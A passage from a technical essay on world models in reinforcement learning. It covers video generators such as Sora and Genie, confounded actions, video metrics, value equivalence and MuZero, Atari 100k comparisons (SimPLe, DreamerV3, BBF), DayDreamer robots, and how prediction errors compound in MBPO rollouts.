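where $k$ is the noise level and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. To make a new clip, Sora starts with a grid of pure noise, sized for the desired length and shape, and removes the noise in small steps under the guidance of the caption. A decoder then turns the patches into pixels.

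Sora generates all the frames of a clip together, so a policy can't observe a finished frame and choose an action that affects the next one. Sora can also extend a clip backwards, and OpenAI showed three videos with different beginnings that all lead to the same ending. A policy can't act in an environment that generates the past to fit a given future. Sora closes none of the three loops (acting, learning and data).

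OpenAI called scaling video models a "promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It cited Sora's videos, in which scenes stayed consistent as the camera moved, objects often persisted while hidden, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. When captions mentioned Minecraft, Sora also rendered the game while controlling the player with what OpenAI called "a basic policy".

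Sora chooses the player's actions only in the sense that it samples them as part of the video, just as it samples the clouds. The actions resemble what players in the training data tend to do. No reward function scores them, and an outside agent can't replace them with its own.

Captions cause a further problem when they mention the outcome. If the caption is "a player scores a basket", a model that matches the data makes the ball go in every time, however bad the throw. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes earlier video models as "overoptimistic" because the ball might teleport to the hoop after a missed shot. A policy trained on such clips would learn that every throw works. In Sora 2, a missed shot rebounds off the backboard, and OpenAI wrote, correctly, that a useful world simulator has to model failure as well as success. However, Sora 2 still gives an outside policy no way to act.

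OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product became unavailable on April 26, 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company dropped both the model and its app while cutting "side projects" that needed a lot of server capacity.

### Genie 3, Genie 4 and the agents inside them

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world one frame at a time:

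$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t},\, a_{1:t},\, c)$$

Here $a_t$ is the user's input at step $t$, such as a keypress. The model finishes each frame before the next input arrives, so the user can react to it. Google DeepMind (2024) started several Genie 2 videos from the same frame and had a human player take different actions in each, which produced different trajectories.

Genie 3 was the first Genie model to run in real time. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported 24 frames a second at 720p, with worlds that stay largely consistent for a few minutes and a visual memory of up to one minute. They note that generating a video frame by frame is generally harder than generating it whole, because inaccuracies accumulate. Users can trigger events, such as a change in the weather, by typing them.

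Parker-Holder and Fruchter also placed an agent in Genie 3's worlds. They gave a goal in words to SIMA, DeepMind's general agent for 3D virtual worlds. SIMA pursued it in a closed loop, sending navigation actions to Genie 3, which generated what came next. Genie 3 did not receive the goal and generated no reward, and the announcement describes no update to SIMA's policy. SIMA could move around directly, but many of the more interesting changes to a world had to come from typed events.

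Researchers have also used video models to evaluate robot policies. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists systems such as WorldGym, which runs existing policies inside a video model and checks whether their success rates there correlate with their real-world success rates. Such a system can help someone pick the best of several policies, but here too the policies only act inside the model and are not trained there.

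DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan gained access on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The model adds sound and lets users reshape a world by typing while it runs. *Genie 4* reports that details and hidden objects can drift, especially in long sessions, and that the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, less than the few minutes DeepMind reported for Genie 3.

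A minute is still more than enough for training in imagination. DreamerV3's Minecraft rollouts cover less than a second of play, and a critic estimates the rewards after that. Genie 3 differs from a training setup like DreamerV3's mostly in the components around the generator.

In one of DeepMind's robotics experiments, a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. As described, the plan is a script of actions in words. If Gemini generated each step from the latest frames, control would be closed-loop, but a caption such as "pick up the pipette" would still leave out the joint movements that a robot's policy has to produce.

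*SIMA 2* (2025) illustrates how an agent can learn in generated worlds if someone adds a source of tasks, a reward and a learning algorithm. After learning from recordings of human play, the agent practised in video games on tasks with three parts: a starting state, an instruction, and a function that checks whether the agent succeeded. People had to create the instructions, and the checks came from outside the agent. For self-improvement in unfamiliar environments, a Gemini model set the tasks and supplied the reward. DeepMind has used the same approach in worlds generated by Genie.

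### When open loop is enough

Many useful generators don't need to model actions, because the user's choices don't alter the signal. For example, someone training a detector for irregular heart rhythms might generate artificial heart recordings to supplement a small collection. The detector's output doesn't change the heartbeat it classifies, so the generator only has to produce rare rhythms realistically and in suitable numbers.

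Weather forecasting is similar in that officials use hurricane forecasts to decide whom to evacuate, but their decisions don't change the storm's path. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026).

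An open-loop generator can even help to improve a policy in such cases. Suppose the situation has a part $w$ that ignores the user's actions and a part $y$ that responds to them:

$$w_{t+1} \sim p(w_{t+1}\mid w_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = f(y_t, a_t, w_t)$$

For the owner of a small battery, $w$ is the price of electricity and $y$ is the battery's charge. The owner can generate 1,000 price sequences, test every charging rule on all of them, and keep the rule that earns the most. The generator produces $w$, simple arithmetic gives $f$, and the policy can react to the price at every step.

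This fails if the battery is big enough to move the price. It also fails for blood glucose if the purpose is to choose insulin doses, because each dose changes the readings that follow. A generator could produce glucose readings that look flawless to a doctor and still be useless for choosing doses.

### Rewards, endings and speed

A policy that trains inside a world model needs a reward as well as the next observation. Video has no built-in reward, so developers usually add a second model that judges success from the frames. The SIMA 2 evaluation checked some tasks in commercial games by detecting on-screen text. That method may not work in a generated world, because Genie 3 often generates legible text only if the text appears in the description of the world.

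Detecting when an episode ends matters as much as predicting rewards. A driving policy might earn one point per step until it crashes. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, driving forever is worth about 333 points, while the return after a crash should be zero. If the video model shows the car driving on after a crash, and nothing else detects the crash, the policy has almost no incentive to avoid crashing. DreamerV3 has a separate continuation head that predicts whether the episode continues.

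Genie 3's 24 frames a second suit a human player but are slow for training a policy. DreamerV3 trains on about 480 imagined steps for each real decision in an Atari game, so a million decisions require 480 million imagined steps. If one frame counted as one step, a single real-time stream would take about 231 days to produce them. Many copies can run in parallel to save time, but running them costs money. *World models: Toward computationally usable embodied AI* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the focus of research is moving from visual fidelity to how much each unit of computation improves the agent's actions.

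Finally, the model has to be accurate in the situations the policy reaches. A generator is trained mostly on common situations, while training in imagination pushes a policy toward whatever yields the most reward inside the model, including situations where the model's predictions are too favorable. Yu and colleagues report that many models look strong when they predict from real histories but "degrade sharply" when a policy acts on histories that the model generated.

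### Actions with hidden causes

In the earlier heater example, the recordings lacked an action that a better policy would take. A model can also get the effect of a common action wrong because of confounding, which occurs when something missing from the recordings influenced both the action and the outcome.

Suppose 100 patients have a severe form of an illness and another 100 have a mild form. A drug lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 60% to 40% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Doctors can tell the cases apart and give the drug to 90 of the patients with severe cases and 10 of those with mild ones. The records contain the treatment and the outcome but not the severity.

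| Treatment | Bad outcomes in the records | Bad outcomes if all 200 patients had this treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 37 of 100 (37%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| No drug | 24 of 100 (24%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A generator that matches the records perfectly will predict a bad outcome for 37% of treated patients and 24% of untreated ones, so a policy trained inside it learns to withhold the drug. The predicted rate of bad outcomes under that policy is 24%, but the actual rate is 40%. Adding more of the same records would make the 24% estimate more precise without correcting it.

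Video has the same problem. A driver may brake for a pedestrian who is still outside the dashboard camera's view. So in the recordings, pedestrians tend to appear just after the car brakes, and a good video model will reproduce this. Inside the model, a policy could reduce its encounters with pedestrians by never braking.

A controller needs $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a_t))$, the distribution of the next observation when someone *sets* the action to $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. Fitting a model to recordings gives $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t)$, the distribution in cases where that action happened to occur. Yu and colleagues give two conditions for learning the effects of actions from recordings: the history must include everything that influenced both the action and what followed, and the data must cover the relevant actions. Otherwise someone has to intervene, for example by resetting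 a robot to the same state several times and trying a different action each time.

DreamerV3 largely avoids confounding because it collects its own data. Its policy chooses actions using the model state, which is computed from the recorded history, and some random sampling. A pedestrian who doesn't appear in that history therefore can't influence the choice, and the random sampling makes the policy try different actions in similar situations.

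The effects of actions are hardest to learn from internet video, because it rarely includes a record of the actions. The first Genie learned interactive environments from unlabelled videos (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*). Other systems use a separate network to infer the actions in human videos. According to Yu and colleagues, when actions are inferred, their effects are generally impossible to determine from the data, even if researchers can reset the environment, because the inferred actions may be wrong.

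### What visual scores can measure

The usual scores for video models don't test any of this. The best known is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A network trained to recognise the content of videos turns every real and every generated clip into a list of features. FVD then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) features:

$$\mathrm{FVD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

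A lower FVD is better, and zero means that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance. But a driving model can have an FVD of zero even if its steering is reversed. Any policy trained in such a model would steer off the road. Suppose the test data contain 500 clips of left turns and 500 matching clips of right turns. Given the 1,000 recorded action sequences, the model generates the matching right turn for every left turn, and the reverse. The generated clips are then the same as the test clips, so the FVD is zero.

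Other common scores compare each generated frame with the recorded frame for the same moment. PSNR measures pixel errors, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares neural network features. These scores would reveal the reversed steering, but they require a recording, so they can't be used to evaluate an action that nobody took. They may also barely change when the model gets a small object wrong, even if that object determines the outcome.

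Wu and colleagues make a related distinction between a coherent video and a consistent world. If a red cup passes behind a box and comes out blue, every frame may follow smoothly from the one before, even though the cup should not have changed color. A robot looking for the red cup would fail to find it.

Yu and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence from visual plausibility at the bottom to usefulness for improving policies at the top. They find that papers on video models for robots often use evidence from the lower levels to support claims about the higher ones. They object to treating visual scores as proof of success at control, and the reversed steering suggests they are right. They still see value in visual scores, which are a fair test of a model meant for making videos and can sometimes correlate with success at control.

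### Objective mismatch and the opposite extreme

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning met this problem before today's video generators existed. They call it *objective mismatch*, because the model is trained on one objective, such as predicting the next observation, while the real goal is a policy that performs well. According to Yu and colleagues, the two objectives are often uncorrelated. A model that was accurate everywhere would be good enough for planning, but no network of limited size can be accurate everywhere. A model that is accurate only where the task requires it can still support a strong policy.

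*Value equivalence* makes precise what such a model has to get right. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, which assigns each state a number, the Bellman update is

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

This update is the expected one-step reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, when $\pi$ chooses the action in $s$. Two models are equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and value function in the set.

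Suppose a robot hits a ball that rolls left or right with equal probability. A ball on the left is worth 10 and a ball on the right is worth 0, so the average is 5. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, the update is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. A model in which the ball always stops in the middle, in a state worth 5, gives exactly the same update for this value function, even though a video of its prediction would be wrong every time.

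The equivalence depends on the task. If the middle becomes a hole worth −10 and both sides are worth 0, the correct update is 0, but the model's update is −9. Fewer inaccurate models give correct updates as the set of policies and value functions they must work for grows.

MuZero, the game-playing agent from DeepMind, comes close to putting this idea into practice. It has three learned functions:

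$$s^0 = h(o_{1:t}), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns observations into a latent state, the second, $g$, predicts the reward and next latent state for an action, and the third outputs a policy and a value. During training, MuZero takes a position from a past game and runs $g$ forward for five steps with the actions the agent took. It trains the predicted rewards to match the real ones, the values to match later outcomes, and the policies to match the results of its search. No part of the loss compares the predicted latent state $s^k$ with the later board or screen. If a background decoration affects none of the three predictions, the latent state can leave it out.

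MuZero cannot render its predictions of the next screen as images, while Sora generates detailed images but does not estimate the value of anything in them. Zidan and colleagues note that MuZero reached superhuman performance in several demanding domains without access to the rules. MuZero closes all three loops, since its search uses predicted states, its policy learns from the search, and it plays new games with the updated policy.

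Latent states learned from one game's rewards and values may omit information that another task needs, and they get little training signal while rewards are rare. DreamerV3 is an intermediate case because it learns from both rewards and reconstructed observations.

### Can video pretraining supply the physics?

Defenders of large video models reasonably reply that the internet has an enormous number of videos of breaking glasses and spilled drinks, while a robotics laboratory may have a few hundred hours of recordings with hardly any. A model trained on those videos should be able to predict roughly what happens when a glass tips over, even in situations the robot has never met. OpenAI relied on a similar idea with Sora, whose consistent scenes and persistent objects emerged from scale, without built-in rules about space or objects.

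The early evidence on physics was mixed. OpenAI conceded that the first Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and that eating did not always change the food. The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds* reports that researchers who tested video generators concluded that "naively scaling is insufficient" for discovering fundamental physical laws. Their models, trained on simple simulated scenes such as moving and colliding balls, predicted familiar kinds of motion well but did badly with unfamiliar ones, apparently because they imitated similar training examples instead of applying a general rule.

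That result is a reason for caution about policies that move outside the training data, but it doesn't refute the case for pretraining. The study used narrow simulated data, while the case for pretraining depends on broad data that would make fewer situations unfamiliar. Sora 2's rebounding basketballs suggest that newer models have also improved. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, objected to Sora on other grounds, calling the prediction of the world through pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure". MuZero is evidence for "wasteful", since it plays well without predicting images. But the progress from Sora to Genie 4 makes "doomed" look too strong, at least for simulating how scenes look and move.

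Predicting physics more accurately would not remove the confounding. A model can predict perfectly how a falling glass breaks and still be wrong about whether a given motor command will knock it over. Pretraining is most useful if a model can learn how things move from broad video and what the controls do from a small set of recordings with known actions. Dreamer 4 tests how few action labels a model needs to learn the controls, and World-in-World tests whether video generators can guide an agent to finish a task.

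## Atari with two hours of play: how much real experience imagination saves

Atari 100k is a widely used test of how well an agent learns from little experience. The agent trains separately on each of 26 Atari games and gets 400,000 frames per game, a little under two hours of play at 60 frames a second. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent makes 100,000 decisions per game. Rainbow, a strong agent that learns without a world model ("model-free"), originally trained on 200 million frames per game, 500 times as many.

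Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). They picked games that existing model-free agents could solve with enough practice, and kept those in which Rainbow or their own agent beat random play within the small budget. Benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform in games that need long exploration.

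### Human-normalised scores

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On the human-normalized scale, random play gets 0% and the human reference player gets 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Breakout of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a professional human player. An agent that scores 10 points is therefore at 29%, and one that scores 84 is at 286%.

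The mean and median human-normalized scores over the 26 games can differ widely. DreamerV3 has a mean of 125% but a median of 49%. In the game scores that Hafner and colleagues list, it beats the human in only seven games but reaches about 680% in Boxing and 620% in Krull. Those two games supply 40% of the total, and without them the mean would be 81%. In Boxing, only 12 points separate the human from random play, so a decent agent gets a very large percentage.

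The median has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the two middle games. An agent could double its normalised score in Krull without changing the median. Many recent papers therefore use the interquartile mean (IQM) instead, which pools the scores from every training run on every game, drops the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest.

### SimPLe: practising on predicted pixels

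The world model in Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, predicts the screen itself. It takes the last four frames and an action, and outputs the reward and a probability for each possible colour value of each pixel in the next frame.

Four frames don't always determine the next one. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player has beaten a group of opponents, but the next group varies. SimPLe encodes this missing information in a few extra bits. During training, a second network computes the bits from the real next frame, and a third learns to predict them. In imagination there is no real next frame, so the model samples the bits from the third network and draws one definite set of opponents instead of a blur.

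Another difficulty is that most of the screen is background. Once the model gives more than 97% probability to a pixel's correct value, SimPLe stops training on that pixel, so more of the training signal comes from small objects such as the ball in Pong.

SimPLe's training cycle resembles DreamerV3's, but each imagined rollout lasts 50 steps. SimPLe used 102,400 real interactions and 15.2 million simulated ones, or about 150 simulated for each real one. In more than half the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to reach the same score, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. SimPLe's advantage was limited to small amounts of experience, and PPO had caught up by 500,000 interactions.

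### Could replay do the same job?

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, doubted that the learned model was responsible for the saving in real experience. Rainbow already keeps a replay buffer of past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. If an agent used a model only to repeat recorded actions from recorded states, a model that predicted those transitions perfectly would return exactly what the buffer contains and use more computation. An imperfect model would presumably do worse.

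On this view, Rainbow lost to SimPLe because its settings were suited to training on 200 million frames. Van Hasselt and colleagues made it learn after every decision instead of every fourth, add up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3, and start learning after 1,600 decisions instead of 20,000. The tuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It replayed 3.2 million transitions, about a fifth of the number SimPLe had simulated. Kaiser and colleagues, who had meanwhile improved SimPLe, accepted the correction and counted 13 wins for each method. A draw still counts against SimPLe, because replaying a transition takes much less computation than generating one.

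Van Hasselt and colleagues also found that one-step imagination can be unstable even with a correct model. In their example there are two states, all rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$, so the right answer is $w = 0$. If training keeps updating the first state, and the model keeps predicting that the second comes next, the target is $0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$, and $w$ grows without limit. Replaying complete episodes avoids this, because they also contain what happened after the second state. (The proof covers linear value estimates, not neural networks.)

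The argument is strongest when the model stays close to recorded transitions. Replay can't show the result of an action nobody took, such as heating the room at 19 degrees, but a model can predict it by generalising from other cases, correctly or not. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar position from theory in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their initial analysis always favoured real data over model data, and they could justify using the model only by including an estimate of how well it generalises.

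So the case for imagination depends on how well models generalise, and SimPLe's successors had much better models.

### Tokens, latent states and diffusion

IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) trains its policy inside the predictions of a transformer. One network compresses each frame into a few tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, and the transformer predicts the next frame's tokens much as a language model predicts words. IRIS reached a mean human-normalized score of 105% and a median of 29%, compared with 33% and 13% for SimPLe. DreamerV3, which uses latent states, later reached 125% and 49%.

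DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) returned to predicting pixels. It is a diffusion model, like Sora, but it generates one frame at a time from recent frames and actions. Its developers argued that compressing a frame into tokens can lose small details that matter for play. In Asterix, for example, an object imagined by IRIS could change from an enemy into a reward and back within a few frames, and a policy can't learn what to avoid from such a sequence. DIAMOND's mean human-normalized score was 146%, but its median, 37%, was below DreamerV3's.

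This comparison supports the idea that details matter, but IRIS and DIAMOND also differ in their networks and in how they generate frames. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *JEDI*, building their agent directly on DIAMOND but moving the diffusion from pixels into a learned latent state a twelfth of the size. The mean score hardly changed, at 145%, but the agents were good at different games. JEDI gained most where DIAMOND was very weak, especially in shooting games. In Demon Attack, DIAMOND's policy stayed in a corner and fired to little effect, while JEDI's tracked its enemies.

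Lim and colleagues suggest that a smaller input gives the policy less to learn, though they present this as an interpretation. They also report the better of two batch sizes for each game, which slightly inflates JEDI's results. Still, a model can evidently do well on average without predicting every pixel, as long as it keeps the details that affect the game, which may take up very little space.

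The best scores are still rising. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71%, ahead of both DIAMOND and DreamerV3.

Better prediction doesn't solve the exploration problem in Freeway. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a reward only when it gets all the way across, which a random policy almost never manages. DreamerV3 scored zero within the two-hour budget, presumably because its reward predictor had no examples of rewards to train on, which left the policy with no reward to learn from in imagination. IRIS scored 31, slightly better than the human, but with a separate exploration setting for this game.

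### Saving data without practising in imagination

EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, also learns a world model but uses it to search before each move. Its mean score was 190% and its median 109%, well above DreamerV3's. Hafner and colleagues consider the comparison difficult because EfficientZero resets levels early, which gives it more varied experience from the same number of frames. Unlike DreamerV3, it also uses higher-resolution images and a signal for lost lives. IRIS uses early resets and the lost-life signal too, so its scores aren't perfectly comparable with DreamerV3's either. Without a run under identical rules, nobody can say how much of EfficientZero's lead comes from search. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero's successor, EfficientZero V2, as the state of the art but compared its own agent only with methods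 that don't search.

Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected planning of this kind to be a better use of a learned model. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, a planning agent tries it, fails, and records real data that correct the model. An agent that trains on imagined transitions may build the false shortcut directly into its policy.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), from 2023, is a stronger challenge to the claim that imagination accounts for the data savings, because it uses no imagined rollouts and no search. It trains a large network with very frequent updates from replay. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) lists the techniques that keep this training from failing, including weight decay and periodic resets of part of the network.

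*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares BBF with many of the agents above and adds a model-free agent of its own. The table combines results from that paper, Hafner and colleagues, and *DyMoDreamer*.

| Agent | How it uses a world model | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Imagination, in pixels | 33% | 13% | – |
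| Tuned Rainbow (2019) | None | 35% | 19% | 18% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Search before each move | 190% | 109% | – |
| IRIS (2022) | Imagination, in tokens | 105% | 29% | 50% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Imagination, in latent states | 125% | 49% | 49% |
| BBF (2023) | None | 225% | 92% | 105% |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Imagination, in pixels | 146% | 37% | 64% |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Imagination, in latent states | 157% | 71% | – |
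| Chen and colleagues (2026) | None | 180% | 105% | 107% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, since papers report different scores for the same agent. Chen and colleagues give DreamerV3 a mean of 112%, while Hafner and colleagues report 125%. But the gap between BBF and the imagination-based agents is large on all three measures. On this benchmark, agents can learn from two hours of play without imagination, and not all of the best agents use it.

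Imagination may still contribute, because these comparisons are between whole agents that differ in network size, losses and number of updates. A direct test would take one agent and replace its imagined rollouts with the same amount of computation on replay.

BBF also has a loss that trains its network to predict its own representations of future states. No policy acts in those predictions, but the loss, like DreamerV3's image reconstruction, lets the network learn from frames without rewards. Some of the data efficiency that people attribute to imagination may come from learning to predict, whether or not a policy practises in the predictions. The loss isn't enough by itself, though. SPR, the earlier model-free agent that BBF took it from, had a mean of 62% and a median of 40%.

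### Replay ratio: paying with computation

Most of these agents use a lot of computation for each real interaction. The usual measure is the replay ratio, which for model-free agents is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN, the agent that Rainbow extends, makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, while BBF does best at a ratio of 8.

Hafner and colleagues report a ratio of 128 for DreamerV3 on Atari 100k, but they count replayed steps, not updates. Each batch contains 1,024 steps, so DreamerV3 makes one update every eight decisions, or 12,500 in total, compared with 800,000 for BBF at its best setting. But each DreamerV3 update also includes imagined rollouts. If these start from every replayed state and last 15 steps, the policy trains on 1,920 imagined steps per real decision, or 192 million over the two hours. That is more than twelve times as many as SimPLe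 simulated, yet Hafner and colleagues put DreamerV3's training time at 0.1 days on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 5 days for SimPLe. Predicting compact latent states instead of screens probably accounts for much of the difference.

Adding updates helps only up to a point, because an agent that has seen only a few minutes of a game can overfit to them and then struggle to learn from later play. Chen and colleagues tested their agent on four games with replay ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The agent improved with every increase in the ratio in Bank Heist, but only up to moderate ratios in Alien and Amidar. In Breakout, it did best with few updates.

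Larger networks can also lower scores. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF from about 39 million parameters to 210 million, its IQM fell from 84% to 72%. (These runs used a replay ratio of 2 to save computation, so the scores are lower than in the table.) Training five ordinary BBF networks and averaging their value estimates instead raised the IQM to 96%, but took about eight times as much computation as a single network.

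DreamerV3 scales more smoothly. Hafner and colleagues trained six versions, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on the game Crafter and on one task from DMLab, a suite of 3D mazes and puzzles. With the other settings fixed, larger models reached higher scores with less interaction, and higher replay ratios reduced the interaction needed further. This is useful to anyone with ample computing power but little data, because it takes no retuning. But two environments are weak evidence for a general rule, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better imagination from that of better representations.

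The largest saving Hafner and colleagues report is on the full DMLab suite. After 100 million frames, DreamerV3 averaged 71.4%, with each task's human-normalised score capped at 100%. IMPALA, a model-free agent built for training on many machines, averaged 31.0% at the same point and 66.3% after a billion frames. Hafner and colleagues describe this as a data-efficiency gain of over 1,000%, but they caution that IMPALA and the other baseline, R2D2+, were not designed for data efficiency. That caveat deserves some weight given the BBF result, and because tuning Rainbow to learn from less data was enough to erase SimPLe's lead. The model-free agents also reached a higher final score, about 85% after 10 billion steps. Hafner and colleagues did not have the resources to run DreamerV3 for that long, so we don't know whether it would have caught up.

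### DayDreamer and the price of a real hour

An Atari emulator can run faster than real time and costs almost nothing, so saving two hours of play has little value in itself. Saving real experience matters more for robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often a person to supervise or reset the scene, and that a failed attempt can break something.

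In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues trained Dreamer on four physical robots, without a simulator. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, with nobody resetting it. SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, learned to roll over in the same time but not to stand or walk. When the researchers then began pushing the robot, it learned within ten minutes of further training to withstand the pushes or get back up quickly. Unlike a policy frozen after training, the robot's policy could adapt because the world model was still being trained on new data, which now included the pushes.

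Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins using camera images, with rewards only for events such as grasping an object or dropping it in the other bin. One reached about 2.5 objects a minute after 8 hours and the other about 3.1 after 10 hours, approaching the speed of a person operating the arm remotely. On the first arm, the model-free agents Rainbow and PPO learned only to pick up objects and drop them back in the same bin. A small wheeled robot learned to drive to a target from camera images in two hours, but a model-free algorithm, DrQ-v2, did about as well on this task.

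The robot results are better evidence for imagination than the Atari scores because the hours saved were on real robots. But like the early Atari comparisons, they are weak evidence that imagination caused the saving. The baselines were SAC, Rainbow and PPO, which weren't tuned for scarce data, and BBF, which came out a year later, shows how much a model-free agent can gain from such tuning.

Rawat concludes that model-based methods are the better choice when interaction is scarce or expensive. How expensive it has to be depends on the model. Suppose training in imagination saves 10 hours on a robot but takes 98 extra hours on a graphics processor that costs $2 an hour. It then saves money if an hour with the robot, including the wages of the person watching it, costs more than about $20. Robot time costs more than that in most laboratories, but time on an Atari emulator never does, so playing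 more is the better choice there.

Elapsed time can matter as much as money. Lim and colleagues report that DIAMOND needs 98 hours on an A100 to learn from two hours of Atari play, and JEDI needs 38. A robot that had to wait for a model like DIAMOND to train would stand still about 98% of the time unless the computation ran on many processors at once. DayDreamer avoided the wait by using a latent model that needs little compute and training it while the robot walked, so the policy kept improving as the robot moved.

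## MBPO: how prediction errors grow along a rollout

Janner and colleagues introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), an agent for controlling simulated robots, in 2019. Like Dreamer, it trains a policy on imagined experience, but its rollouts are very short, sometimes a single step. They kept the rollouts short because a model that predicts one step well can be far off after a few hundred steps.

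### From one step to many

A dynamics model usually trains on recorded transitions. Every input is a state that really occurred, and the loss measures how well the model predicts the next one. In a rollout, only the first input is real. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, write out the consequence for a model of a small four-rotor drone. If $x_t$ is the real state, $a_t$ the action and $e_t$ the error that has built up so far, the model $h$ predicts

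$$\hat x_{t+1} = h(x_t - e_t,\ a_t)$$

If the model predicts the drone's height 5 centimetres too low at one step, it starts the next step from that wrong height and adds a new error. After enough steps, the input may be a combination of height, speed and tilt that never occurred in the training data. A low training loss is not evidence that the model is accurate on such inputs.

Suppose an imagined rollout has a 1% chance at each step of permanently leaving the true trajectory. The chance that it is still on that trajectory after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$. About 14% of rollouts have left it after 15 steps, the length of a DreamerV3 rollout, and about 96% have left it after 333 steps. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of roughly 333 steps, since this horizon is $1/(1-0.997)$.

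This picture treats all errors as equal and permanent. In practice, once a rollout diverges from the true trajectory, the model is more likely to make further errors because its inputs are now unfamiliar. Other errors shrink on their own or don't affect the reward.

How errors grow depends on the environment as well as the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this with a Lipschitz constant, $L$, which is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $H$ steps is at most

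$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

| $L$ | Largest error after 15 steps | Largest error after 333 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| 1 | $15\epsilon$ | $333\epsilon$ |
| 1.2 | $72\epsilon$ | about $10^{27}\epsilon$ |

Systems with $L$ below 1 are called contractive. A real room is an example, because it loses heat faster when it is warmer. If a model's predicted temperature is half a degree too high, the model will predict slightly too much heat loss, and the error will fade. A pole balanced on its end behaves in the opposite way, because a small error in its predicted tilt soon becomes a large one.

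### The simulation lemma

Errors in predicted states matter to an agent through their effect on the return. The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's return in terms of the model's one-step errors. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

In one common form, all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and predicted rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon_r$. The predicted and true distributions of the next state differ by at most $\epsilon_p$ in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most $\epsilon_p$. Then for every policy $\pi$, the true value $V^\pi$ and the value inside the model $\hat V^\pi$ satisfy

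$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le \frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R\,\epsilon_p}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

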